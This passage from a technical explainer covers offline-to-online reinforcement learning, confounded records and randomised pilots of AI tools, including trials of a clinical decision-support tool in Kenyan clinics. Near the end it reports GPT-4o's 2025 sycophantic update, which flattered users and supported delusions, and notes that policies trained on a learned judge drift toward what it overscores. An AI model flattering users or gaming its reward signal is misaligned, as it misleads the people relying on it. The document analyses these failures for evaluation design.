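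The calculation assumes that staff make mistakes at the same rates whatever the action and the outcome. If they were more likely to tick the box after a failure, the equations would no longer hold. The result is also very sensitive to the error rates. If the analyst assumes that staff tick the box for 21% of easy cases, and the true figure is 20%, the estimate for A falls from 60% to 51%. At 22%, the equations give a negative number of successes in hard cases, which at least shows that something is wrong.

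Operators could measure the error rates by recording the true difficulty of some new cases. Estimating the 20% figure with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,600 easy cases, while comparing A and B directly would take 560 trials. But labelling a case doesn't change how anyone handles it, so the 1,600 labelled cases might still be easier to collect.

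## Offline-to-online fine-tuning

The methods in the previous section use real trials to correct an estimate taken from old records. In *offline-to-online fine-tuning*, a learner trains a policy on the records, then keeps adjusting it while it acts in the real environment. Engineers mainly use fine-tuning to improve a policy, but the new results could also correct errors the policy learned from the records. Whether they do depends on how the training weights old and new data, and on which actions the policy still tries.

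### The procedure

Most methods train two functions. The policy chooses actions, and the *value estimate*, written $Q(s,a)$, predicts the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Fine-tuning then goes as follows:

1. Load the policy and the value estimate from offline training.
2. Let the policy act in the real environment, usually with some randomness in its choices.
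3. Store each step (state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$) in a *replay buffer*.
4. Draw a random batch of stored steps and move $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the policy would take next and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards.
5. Shift the policy towards actions with higher values, and return to step 2.

The designer has to decide whether and how to reuse the offline data during fine-tuning. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to reuse it. One is to load all of it into the replay buffer and add new steps as they arrive. If the buffer starts with a million old steps, about 95% of each batch will still be old, on average, after 50,000 new ones. The other is to keep old and new steps in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every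 batch from each, often half. The designer can also discard the offline data and train only on new steps.

### Four methods and the problems behind them

AWAC (Nair and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of policies drifting towards actions the data don't cover, where value estimates are often too high. It trains the policy to imitate stored actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than the policy's average. Online interaction adds new steps to the buffer, which gives the policy more actions to imitate.

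Step 4 can cause the same problem because the records may not include the next action $a'$. IQL (Kostrikov and colleagues, 2021) never evaluates actions missing from the records. It estimates what the better actions in the records achieve in each state by giving results above the current estimate more weight than results below it.

Conservative Q-learning lowers its value estimates for poorly supported actions, and can push them far below any reward the policy actually receives. Cal-QL (Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) stops these estimates from falling below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the records.

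RLPD (Ball and colleagues, 2023) skips offline training. It starts with a random policy, draws half of each batch from the old data and makes many updates for every real step. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested RLPD on nine datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking robots. It averaged about 96 points without offline training and 99 with it, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Most of the benefit of the old data in these tasks therefore seems to come from replaying it during online training.

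### Why performance often falls at first

A policy often gets worse early in fine-tuning before it improves. One cause, which Cal-QL addresses, is that conservative training can push value estimates too low. Suppose the policy's usual action earns 50 points, but training has lowered its estimate to 10. The policy then tries another action, which earns 20. If the estimate for the new action reaches 20 before new results raise the estimate for the usual one, the policy switches to the worse action. It doesn't switch back until the estimate for the usual action recovers. If the reference policy earns 40, Cal-QL keeps that estimate at 40 or above, which prevents the switch.

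Another cause is forgetting. When training uses only new steps, nothing keeps the value estimate accurate in situations that appear only in the old data. Li, Ni and colleagues tracked the estimate's error on the old data in two typical runs that started from Cal-QL. In the run where the offline policy performed much worse than the recorded behavior, the squared error rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps and the values diverged. The error peaked near 100, without divergence, in the run where the policy outperformed the recorded behavior.

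In the settings where the offline policy clearly outperformed the records, plain fine-tuning lowered its score by an average of 0.35 at the worst point of the first 50,000 steps, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. Keeping the offline method's restrictions during fine-tuning reduced the fall to 0.16, and replaying the old records as well reduced it to 0.07. A temporary fall does no harm in a simulator, but in the service from the running example, a fall of 10 percentage points over 1,000 cases would mean 100 more failures.

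### What replaying old records does to a shared error

Restrictions and replay protect what the policy learned offline, including its mistakes. Suppose a larger service has 10,000 records of each action, with the usual recorded success rates of 90% for A and about 65% for B. It then tries each action in 100 fresh cases. The agent can't see how difficult a case is, so difficulty doesn't affect its choices and the fresh results are interventional. If they match the true rates, the estimates depend on the weighting:

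| How the training combines the results | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools all old and new cases | 89.7% | about 65% | A |
| Gives old and new averages equal weight | 75% | about 68% | A |
| Uses only the new cases | 60% | 70% | B |

The estimate for A from the new cases alone has a standard error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to rank B first about 93% of the time. If the old records and the new cases are weighted equally, the ranking still matches the old records. The new cases would need about 71% of the weight to reverse it.

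More trials of A would eventually correct the pooled estimate, but it would take about 46,000 to bring A below the recorded rate for B. The equally weighted estimate would stay at 75% however long the agent runs.

Drawing half of each batch from the old records isn't quite the same as weighting each action's averages equally. In the original service, A accounts for 35% of the records, and the fine-tuned policy starts by using A every time. Out of 200 sampled steps, about 35 will be old cases with A, 65 old cases with B, and 100 new cases with A. The estimate for A then settles at

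$$\frac{35\times 90\% + 100\times 60\%}{135} \approx 68\%$$

This is still above B's 65%, so the agent normally keeps using A. It would switch only if fresh steps made up more than about 62% of each batch.

In this example, every case ends after one action. In a longer task, the target in step 4 also contains the value estimate for the next state. If that estimate is wrong, the error affects the update even when the step is newly collected. Dropping the old records therefore doesn't correct the estimate at once, because the inherited values still affect the targets.

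No fixed mix of recorded and new data suits every dataset. Choosing a 50:50 mix amounts to guessing how biased the records are. The impossibility results in the previous section show that no mix can help a lot when the records are good without doing some harm when they are bad.

### How a penalty can keep an underrated action untried

Training only on new cases will soon correct the estimate for A, but not the estimate for an underrated action that the agent never tries, like D in the earlier service, where C succeeds in 60% of cases and D in 70%. Suppose this time that the offline estimate for D is 65%. This is too low but still above C's 60%, so an agent without a penalty would try D and find out how good it is.

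Suppose D has few records, and the learner subtracts 10 points from D's score for uncertainty. D then scores 55%, so the agent chooses C. New cases of C provide no information about D, so neither the uncertainty about D nor the penalty shrinks.

Removing the penalty when fine-tuning starts would solve the problem here, but it wouldn't be enough with the original records, which put D at 50%. In that case, the agent would also need a reason to try actions that look worse, such as a bonus for uncertainty or a set number of random trials. Random variation in its choices will produce some trials of D, but perhaps only a few, and replayed data can outweigh them.

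Shin and colleagues also criticize methods that keep offline restrictions in place online, because these often leave too little room for improvement. Measurements by Li, Ni and colleagues support this. In settings where the offline policy was clearly better than the records, the average gain after 500,000 steps was 0.32 with the restrictions and 0.47 when the agent dropped them and collected 5,000 new steps before its first update. The restrictions had reduced the early fall, so a designer who drops them needs some other limit on harm, such as those in the section on keeping trials safe.

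### Whether to preserve the policy or the records

Li, Ni and colleagues propose comparing the offline policy's average score in the environment with the average score of the recorded episodes, and preserving whichever scores higher. An agent can preserve the policy by collecting new steps before the first update or by keeping the offline restrictions. It can preserve the knowledge in the records by replaying them, with or without resetting its networks to random values.

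The experiments tested the rule on 21 datasets of simulated robot tasks. Pairing each dataset with three offline training methods gave 63 settings. Each run had 500,000 online steps. In every setting, the experiments compared the better of two methods that preserve the policy with the better of two that replay the records.

| Offline policy compared with the records | What the rule predicts | Settings | Results that matched | Opposite results |
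|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | Preserving the policy works better | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| About equal | Both work equally well | 8 | 2 | none |
| Clearly worse | Replaying the records works better | 23 | 19 | 1 |

The rule's prediction matched 45 of the 63 results and was the opposite of 3. The other 15 were near misses, such as a tie where the rule predicted a winner. Always predicting that the policy would win would have been right in 27 settings, so the rule adds information. Its accuracy depends somewhat on what counts as "about equal". The main analysis used a margin of 0.05, and with a margin of 0.1 only 37 results match.

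Following the rule would be a mistake in the running example. The operators succeed in 74% of cases and the learned policy in 60%, so under the rule the manager would keep replaying the records. But the records make A look better. The operators do well because they can see how difficult each case is, which the records omit, so the agent can't learn it from them. Training on new cases alone would lead the agent to choose B and succeed in 70% of cases.

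Li, Ni and colleagues assume that the records and the new steps come from the same environment, so they don't claim that the rule covers such cases. A high average in the records shows that the people who acted did well, but not that a learner with less information can do the same.

### Replacing the inherited value estimate

If the offline value estimate causes the trouble, a designer can add a new one. The method of Shin and colleagues, OPT, uses 300,000 online steps. For the first 25,000, it runs the offline policy unchanged. It then trains a new value estimate on the old records and the new steps together. From then on, it improves the policy using a weighted average of the two estimates:

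$$(1-\kappa)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \kappa\,Q_{\text{new}}$$

In the maze tasks, for instance, $\kappa$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during fine-tuning. The average final scores on the same expert scale were:

| Simulated tasks | Datasets | Without OPT | With OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking | 9 | 84 | 104 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 78 | 94 |
| Handling objects with a robotic hand | 4 | 50 | 77 |

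The largest gain came on recordings of a two-legged robot moving at random, where the score rose from 0.1 to 88. These recordings have almost nothing in common with good walking, so the old estimate is of little use. In such cases, Shin and colleagues relied mainly on the new estimate from the start. With a better dataset, they shifted weight to it gradually. The weighting matters in hard tasks. Giving the two estimates equal weight throughout lowered the average score in the two largest mazes from 84 to 67. Somebody therefore has to judge, before fine-tuning begins, how far the recordings can be trusted.

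In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrain only a policy, which learns to imitate the records. They then create a value estimate, train it briefly on the records (usually for 10,000 updates), and begin a million steps of online training. They argue that most recorded attempts at hard tasks fail, so a value estimate trained on them for a long time becomes too pessimistic and adapts slowly.

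They added this change to four existing methods and tested it on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks from the OGBench collection. On one three-cube task, it raised one method's final success rate from 31% to 98% and another's from 38% to 68%. On a four-cube task, however, one method's success rate fell from 90% to 72%, and success on a few tasks remained at or near zero with or without the change. The change produced no consistent gain on three further tasks from another collection, Robomimic.

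Final scores also don't measure how well a method performs during online training. On five tasks in a scene with drawers and other objects, one method began online training with an average success rate of 84% when it kept its offline value estimate, and 8% without one. Both versions finished at 100%. They are equally good in a simulator, but on a real machine the version without the estimate would fail far more often before reaching 100%.

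Neither approach would correct the error about A. Both train the new value estimate on the old records, so the estimate for A would again be 90%, and both keep those records in the replay buffer. They can remove errors that come from offline training, such as excessive pessimism, but not errors in the data.

### Dividing the steps among several policies

The best offline policy isn't always the one that improves most online. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) train 16 policies on the same records, using four methods (AWAC, IQL, Cal-QL and ReBRAC) with four combinations of settings each. They then divide a million online steps among the policies. Each round gives one policy 4,000 steps of training and 1,000 steps of evaluation. The program then fits a straight line to that policy's latest scores and predicts how good it could soon become,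 with a margin for uncertainty. The next round goes to the policy that would need the smallest margin to beat the best score so far.

The strategies scored as follows on 23 datasets of simulated tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions, and 100 to the best policy that fine-tuning any of the 16 could have produced.

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Use a random offline policy without fine-tuning | 16 |
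| Use the best offline policy without fine-tuning | 29 |
| Spend all the steps on one random policy | 64 |
| Divide the steps equally among all 16 | 63 |
| Choose a policy to train in each round | 82 |

The last strategy was weaker on two tasks, scoring 65 on swimming and 54 on four-legged walking. Policies for these tasks went a long time without improving, so the program sometimes used up its steps looking for one that would improve. When Bozkurt and colleagues cut the budget to 750,000 steps, the strategy's overall average fell to 77.

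This selection uses real scores rather than the records, so it can reject a policy that only looked good offline. But it helps only if the candidates differ. If all 16 policies had learned from the service's records, they would all begin by choosing A, and selecting among them would make no difference until one of them tried B.

The advantage of fine-tuning may also be unusually large in this study because the offline policies were so poor. In the three mazes, they did worse on average than random actions. On three hopping datasets, even the best offline policy scored only about 1.

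### How many steps the studies used

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, Su, Luo and Zhang (2025) tested several fine-tuning methods, including IQL and Cal-QL, in 12 simulated environments and call the existing methods "overall ineffective". Their agents start with no records, learn online for a while and then use their own past steps as an offline dataset. In one version, an agent spends 1.1 million steps on learning, collecting data and checking its policies, and another 400,000 on fine-tuning.

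Offline training itself helped on some tasks. On one kitchen task with a budget of 1.05 million steps, it raised the average score from 72 to 146, where 100 is the score ordinary online learning reached after 1.5 million steps. Both averages had standard errors of 30 points or more. Hidden confounding can't explain the poor fine-tuning results, because the agents had chosen every recorded action themselves, using only what they could observe.

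Across the five studies, fine-tuning took between 300,000 and 1 million steps. That is a modest number in simulation, where a program can run them quickly and without risk. How it compares with a real budget depends on what counts as a step:

- **The service:** Each case is one step, so 300,000 steps means 300,000 cases. Comparing A and B directly takes 560.
- **A hospital:** If each patient requires ten treatment decisions, 300,000 steps means 30,000 patients.
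- **A robot arm:** An attempt in Li, Zhang and colleagues' OGBench tasks lasts up to 500 to 1,000 steps. A million steps therefore means at least 1,000 to 2,000 attempts, while researchers often compare real robot policies on 10 to 60.
- **A fast machine that needs no resetting:** At 20 actions a second, 300,000 steps take about four hours, which may be affordable.

Shorter runs produced much weaker results. Li, Ni and colleagues also report the best score that each of six fine-tuning methods reached within 50,000 steps. Averaged over 63 settings, every method scored below the better of the offline policy and the records, by 0.02 to 0.15. After 500,000 steps, all six scored above it, by 0.09 to 0.30. The early scores look worse partly because some datasets consist entirely of successful demonstrations, which are hard to beat. Even so, the results give little reason to expect these methods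 to repair a policy with a few hundred real trials.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The old and new data in all five studies come from the same simulated environment. The studies are therefore good tests of poor coverage, where the records lack examples of good behaviour and new interaction supplies them, but much weaker tests of hidden confounding. In OGBench, for example, the recordings come from a scripted expert whose choices depended on more than the current state. However, the state and the action still determined what happened next, so the expert's unrecorded reasons didn't distort the apparent effect of its actions.

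The benchmarks by Linial and colleagues, described in the previous section, are an exception because some of their datasets contain hidden confounding. A useful experiment would fine-tune policies trained on those datasets while varying the share of old records in each batch. If the calculation for A and B is a fair guide, a larger share of old records would help when the main problem is coverage and hurt when it is confounding.

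### Fine-tuning on a learned reward

So far the reward in step 3 has been a real outcome. In other systems, a learned model supplies the reward, as when developers train a language model against a reward model. The agent then produces new behaviour, but its scores still come from a model trained on the old data.

Suppose the service can't wait to see whether each case succeeds, so it trains an automated judge on the old records and uses the judge's scores as rewards. The judge gives every case handled with A a 90% chance of success, but the true rate is 60%. The agent's average reward for using A is 90% after 100 fresh cases and still 90% after 100,000, because the actual outcomes are never used in training. Dropping the old records from the buffer doesn't help, because every new score contains the same error.

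Fine-tuning can also make such an error worse, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge scores too highly. Language models did this in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

Many systems mix real and learned feedback. For example, a robot may move a real arm while a learned detector classifies camera images to determine whether the arm has picked up a cube. New data from the real arm will correct wrong predictions about how it moves. But if the detector counts a near miss as a success, the robot may learn to produce near misses. Fine-tuning entirely inside a world model corrects neither kind of error, because the model also generates the next states.

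Training needs some data on real outcomes. Asghari and colleagues' system updated its reward model as new labels arrived, which added information that the old data lacked. A tester with a small budget can instead check a random sample of the judge's scores against real outcomes. If the judge predicts 90% for A, 13 checked cases are usually enough to show that it is wrong. The developers can then correct the judge before training the policy on it any further.

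## Randomised pilot deployments

Thirteen trials of A can show that its predicted success rate is wrong, but not how the service would perform if the learned policy ran it. Operators may override the policy, customers may react to it, and the software may be slow. A *randomised pilot* tests all of this together. The new system handles a limited number of randomly chosen real cases, and the remaining cases provide a comparison. The pilot therefore gives interventional data about the system as people use it.

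### Designing the pilot

The designers first have to decide what to assign at random. In the service, they could randomly assign each case to the policy or the operators. If the policy always uses A, it will succeed in 60% of its cases, compared with 74% for the operators. About 140 cases in each group will usually be enough to show this difference.

Drawing lots for each case isn't always practical. A clinician who learns something from a decision-support tool can't forget it for the next patient. In such settings, designers randomise clinicians or whole clinics. As with repeated trials at one site, this costs precision. If each operator handles $m$ cases, and the outcomes of two cases with the same operator have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of cases required grows by a factor of

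$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 cases per operator and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the service would need about 270 cases and 14 operators in each group. Extra cases can't make up for having too few operators. With five operators, a group could never give more information than 100 independent cases would, however many cases it handled.

Designers can also randomise by time. A service with a single queue could use the policy on randomly chosen days and let the operators decide on the other days. This works badly if one day's decisions affect the next, for example because customers with unsolved problems call back in the morning.

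The comparison group should get whatever people would otherwise get, over the same period. Comparing the pilot with last year's results would mix the effect of the system with everything else that has changed since. The analysis should also keep each case in its randomly assigned group, even if an operator overrode the system. Suppose operators follow the policy in every easy case but use B in 80% of the hard ones. Where they follow the policy, 83% of cases succeed, which looks much better than 74%. But across all the cases assigned to the policy, including the overridden ones, the success rate is 74%, so the policy has not improved it.

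Before the pilot starts, the designers should write down the main outcome, when they will measure it, and which results would end the pilot or allow it to expand. If they want to check the results as they arrive, they need a sequential test (see the section on the number of trials). They should usually require less evidence to stop for harm than to expand, since stopping a good system early only delays its benefits.

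Expanding in steps limits the damage from a bad system. Suppose the service handles 4,000 cases a month, and the policy gets a larger random share of them each month:

| Share of cases given to the policy | Cases with the policy | Smallest loss the month would usually reveal | Extra failures if the policy trails by 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | about 14 points | 11 |
| 10% | 400 | about 6 points | 56 |
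| 50% | 2,000 | about 3.5 points | 280 |
| 100% | 4,000 | none, because no comparison group remains | 560 |

The policy would cause about 11 extra failures in the first month, which would usually be long enough to detect its actual shortfall. The last row is a reason to keep a small random share of cases on the old system even after a successful expansion. If a company has to install the system one site at a time, it can randomise the order and use the sites still waiting as the comparison group.

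### Why a release to volunteers is not a randomised pilot

Companies often release a new system first to people who ask for it or to a few chosen customers, and then widen access. This limits harm and is a good way to find software faults. But early users may differ from everyone else, so comparing the two groups can mislead in the same way as the old records can.

Suppose half of the service's customers volunteer for the new policy, and 80% of the volunteers' cases are easy. Only 20% of the other customers' cases are then easy. The policy, which always uses A, succeeds in 81% of the volunteers' cases, while the operators succeed in about 65% of the rest. The policy appears 16 points better, but a randomised pilot across all customers would show it to be 14 points worse.

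The company could fix the comparison by randomly assigning volunteers to the policy or the operators. The operators would have succeeded in about 83% of the volunteers' cases, so the policy would turn out slightly worse even for this group. This comparison would be fair, but only for people like the volunteers. Demirel and colleagues describe a health study that recruits people who agree to share smart watch data. These people probably have healthier habits and less heart failure than average, so the study may underestimate how much regular jogging would help the general population.

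### What randomised trials have revealed about detailed records

In the running example, a manager could avoid a pilot by recording difficulty, because it is the only hidden factor. Advertising is a harder test of this approach, because platforms record a great deal about their users and can run very large experiments.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook from late 2019 and early 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.3 million users. Each experiment compared a test group that could see the advertiser's ads with a control group that could not. The comparison gave the *lift*, the percentage by which the ads increased an action such as a purchase.

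They then set the control group aside and tried to recover the lift from the test group alone, by comparing users who had seen the ads with users who had not. An advertiser without an experiment has to do the same. To correct for differences between these users, they had more than 5,000 recorded features, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's own estimates of how likely each user was to respond. One method, propensity score matching, compared users with similar predicted chances of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, used predictions of both exposure and outcome. The median lifts were:

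| Action | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A small hidden difference between users can cause such errors. Suppose 1,050 of every 100,000 people who saw an ad bought the product, and 1,000 would have bought it anyway. The true lift is 5%. But if only 850 of every 100,000 apparently similar people who didn't see the ad bought it, the estimated lift is about 24%.

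The platform creates this difference by showing ads to the people it expects to respond. It chooses them in a rapid series of auctions and doesn't keep all the data that decided each one. Gordon and colleagues therefore think the missing data are a bigger problem than the statistical methods. They doubt advertisers could do better, since advertisers usually have less data than Facebook.

The table compares medians across many campaigns, so it doesn't give the error for any particular one. The methods did better on campaigns aimed at new customers and on campaigns where more of the test group never saw the ad. The advertisers had chosen to run experiments, and Gordon and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to advertisers who didn't.

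Much of the error in the Women's Health Initiative's observational results on hormone therapy came from who entered the study and when. Many of the women on hormone therapy had started it before they joined. A woman who had a heart attack or stroke soon after starting was less likely to end up in the treated group, so the study missed many of the early harms. Demirel and colleagues describe this as a form of selection bias.

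This can reverse a result. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 women have a heart attack each year without the therapy. With it, 15 do in the first year and 4 in each later year. Over five years, the therapy leads to 31 heart attacks per 1,000 women instead of 25. But researchers who recruit women after a year of successful treatment would see only the 4 a year and conclude that the therapy protects them.

Researchers could largely correct this by counting only women who started the therapy shortly after joining the study. The correction doesn't require a new trial, though the trial revealed the problem. It may be incomplete for stroke, where experts suspect other hidden factors, according to De Bartolomeis and colleagues.

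Well-designed studies of old records can do much better. The RCT DUPLICATE initiative used insurance records to emulate 32 clinical trials, and its results agreed better with the trials' results when researchers could closely copy a trial's design. Copying the design means choosing the same kinds of patients, comparing the same treatments, and counting outcomes from the start of treatment. This removes errors like the one in the hormone study.

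Researchers can also look for warning signs without running a trial. Demirel and colleagues cite a study of a COVID-19 vaccine that used *negative controls*, comparisons in which the treatment should make no difference. For example, a vaccine can't protect anyone on the day of the injection. If vaccinated people have fewer infections than unvaccinated people that day, the groups differ in some other way, and the researchers need to adjust for more factors.

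These successes weaken the case for a pilot when the records contain the main reasons behind past choices. They are little help when the records omit those reasons, as they omit difficulty in the running example. It's also hard to know how closely an emulation would match a trial without running the trial.

### Two trials of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics

Some medical AI systems have been tested in trials with real patients. An early example is RL-DITR, which learned to recommend insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes through reinforcement learning and had a small clinical trial in 2023. A small trial can show whether doctors can use the recommendations and whether the doses are obviously wrong, but it reveals little about rare harms. If none of the 20 patients in a trial has a dangerous fall in blood sugar, the true risk could still be as high as 14%.

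AI Consult has had much larger tests. Penda Health uses this tool in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where the language model GPT-4o checks a clinician's notes in the background during each visit. It returns a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for optional advice, or a red alert. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

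*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. A random half of the clinicians in each clinic received an AI decision-support tool. For the other half, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which group each visit came from, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

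The pilot also exposed problems that earlier tests had missed. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice sometimes arrived too late. At first, about the same share of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only clinicians with the tool saw the alerts. After Penda reworked the software and started coaching clinicians to use the tool, that share fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other.

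Because only one group got this coaching, the 13% reduction measures the effect of the tool and the coaching together. The physicians could also judge care only from the clinicians' notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. This is most likely for errors in recording patients' histories, which fell by 32%.

The patients' reports were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 19,000 replies in each group, even if outcomes didn't depend on which clinician a patient saw. The study had fewer than 8,000 in each, because only 38% to 39% of patients had follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o,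 funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The main outcome of a later trial was patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. A treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. An expert panel that did not know which group each patient was in decided which cases qualified. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

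Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool reduced failures.

The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 24 saw clinicians without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics rather than between treatments. Such imbalances are more likely when a trial randomises 103 clinicians than when it randomises thousands of patients individually.

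Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer per 1,000 patients. Their best estimate was about five fewer, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better in the group with the tool. These better ratings may not have led to clearly fewer failures because most patients recover within two weeks whatever the quality of their care, or because the records improved more than the care did. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

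The result also depends on how clinicians used the tool. Reviewers judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured the tool's performance in ordinary practice, not how well it could work if clinicians followed more of the good advice.

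An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Agweyu and colleagues set no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective, because clinicians remained in charge of treatment. Both studies used GPT-4o, so their results may not apply to newer models.

### When the outcome measure is wrong

A pilot with fair groups and plenty of cases can still favour the wrong system if it measures the wrong thing. A well-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT even supported delusions and destructive ideas. By 29 April, OpenAI had announced that it was withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people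 were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before its release. The company also ran *A/B tests*, which normally assign users at random to one of two versions, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But the favourable A/B results persuaded OpenAI to go ahead, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

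OpenAI believes that its changes to the training process weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The A/B tests also relied on users' reactions, so if people enjoy flattery, the tests would favour the same behaviour that training on their approval had encouraged. OpenAI later acknowledged that the tests lacked the right signals and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

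Real interaction therefore doesn't expose an error built into the outcome measure. The flawed measure from the first section, which counts a case as a success when the customer stops complaining, can reverse a pilot's result. Suppose A solves the problem in 60% of cases, but three-quarters of the other customers give up complaining, so its recorded success rate is 90%. B solves the problem in 70% of cases, and only a third of the others give up, so its recorded rate is 80%. Someone running a randomised comparison with about 155 cases in each group would usually conclude that A is better.

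A second measure could have revealed the problem. For example, OpenAI could have asked reviewers to check a random sample of conversations for agreement with false claims, without telling them which version wrote each answer. If the old version agreed with 10% of false claims and the new one with 40%, about 25 conversations with false claims from each version would usually show the difference. This works only if someone thinks to look for sycophancy. The testers' doubts were a reason to look further, even though they couldn't be scored precisely.

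One outcome measure in the first Penda study could be similarly misleading. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the physicians judged some of their medication inappropriate (7.9%) than if all of it was appropriate (12.3%). A clinic that treated fewer outside visits as a sign of better care might reward unnecessary prescriptions. Korom and colleagues suggest that this measure partly reflects whether patients feel they got the medication they wanted.

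Automated judges can introduce a related error. When GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes, it estimated that the tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5%, while the physicians' ratings showed a 12.7% reduction. Korom and colleagues say that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly, because AI Consult uses one to check them. An automated judge that favours the same kind of notes would then overstate the improvement.

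### Harms and reactions that a pilot can miss

Even with a good outcome measure, some harms are too rare for a pilot to detect. In the second Penda trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the group with the tool died or went to hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the results were compatible with anything from 70% lower odds to nearly double the odds. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

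Other harms take too long to appear during a short pilot. In the same trial, clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 5.5% of eligible adults without the tool and 4.7% with it. The difference could be due to chance, but if the tool did lead clinicians to miss cases, most of the resulting strokes and heart disease would occur long after the 14-day follow-up. Researchers can keep following both groups after the pilot ends, or measure an early sign such as missed diagnoses instead, provided it reliably predicts the later harm.

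People in the two groups may also affect each other, which statisticians call *interference*. One clinician in the first Penda study said that the better notes written by the tool's users had influenced colleagues without it. Suppose the tool reduces the error rate from 40% to 32%, but colleagues without it learn enough to reduce theirs to 36%. The pilot then measures a 4-point improvement instead of 8, and needs about four times as many cases to detect it. Randomising whole clinics would reduce contact between the groups, but with only 16 clinics, differences between them could easily hide the effect.

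Interference can also make a system look better than it is. If cases under the new system take up more of a specialist's time, cases in the comparison group may wait longer and have worse outcomes. Much of the system's apparent advantage then comes from harming the comparison group, and that part disappears when every case uses the system and competes for the same specialist.

Expanding a system beyond its pilot sites can bring in different people. Penda is a private network with regular audits and feedback for clinicians, and nearly all its clinics are in the city. A tool that adds little at Penda might help more in a rural clinic with less support, or its advice might be useless there because the recommended tests aren't available. In the running example, a pilot at a branch with mostly easy cases could favour A even though B is better for the service as a whole. Choosing pilot sites at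 random from all the places that may eventually use the system reduces this problem.

People's behaviour may also change as they get used to the system. In the first month at Penda, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, and the confidence interval included no effect. In the following seven weeks, they were 12.7% lower. Penda had added coaching and improved the software by then, so practice alone may not explain the change. But clinicians seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without it.

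In a longer pilot, the benefit might continue to grow, or clinicians might start to rely on the tool and lose some of their own skill. Switching the tool off for a random group of experienced users would help show which is happening. It wouldn't show how those clinicians would have worked if they had never used the tool, so the pilot would also need some clinicians who go without it throughout.
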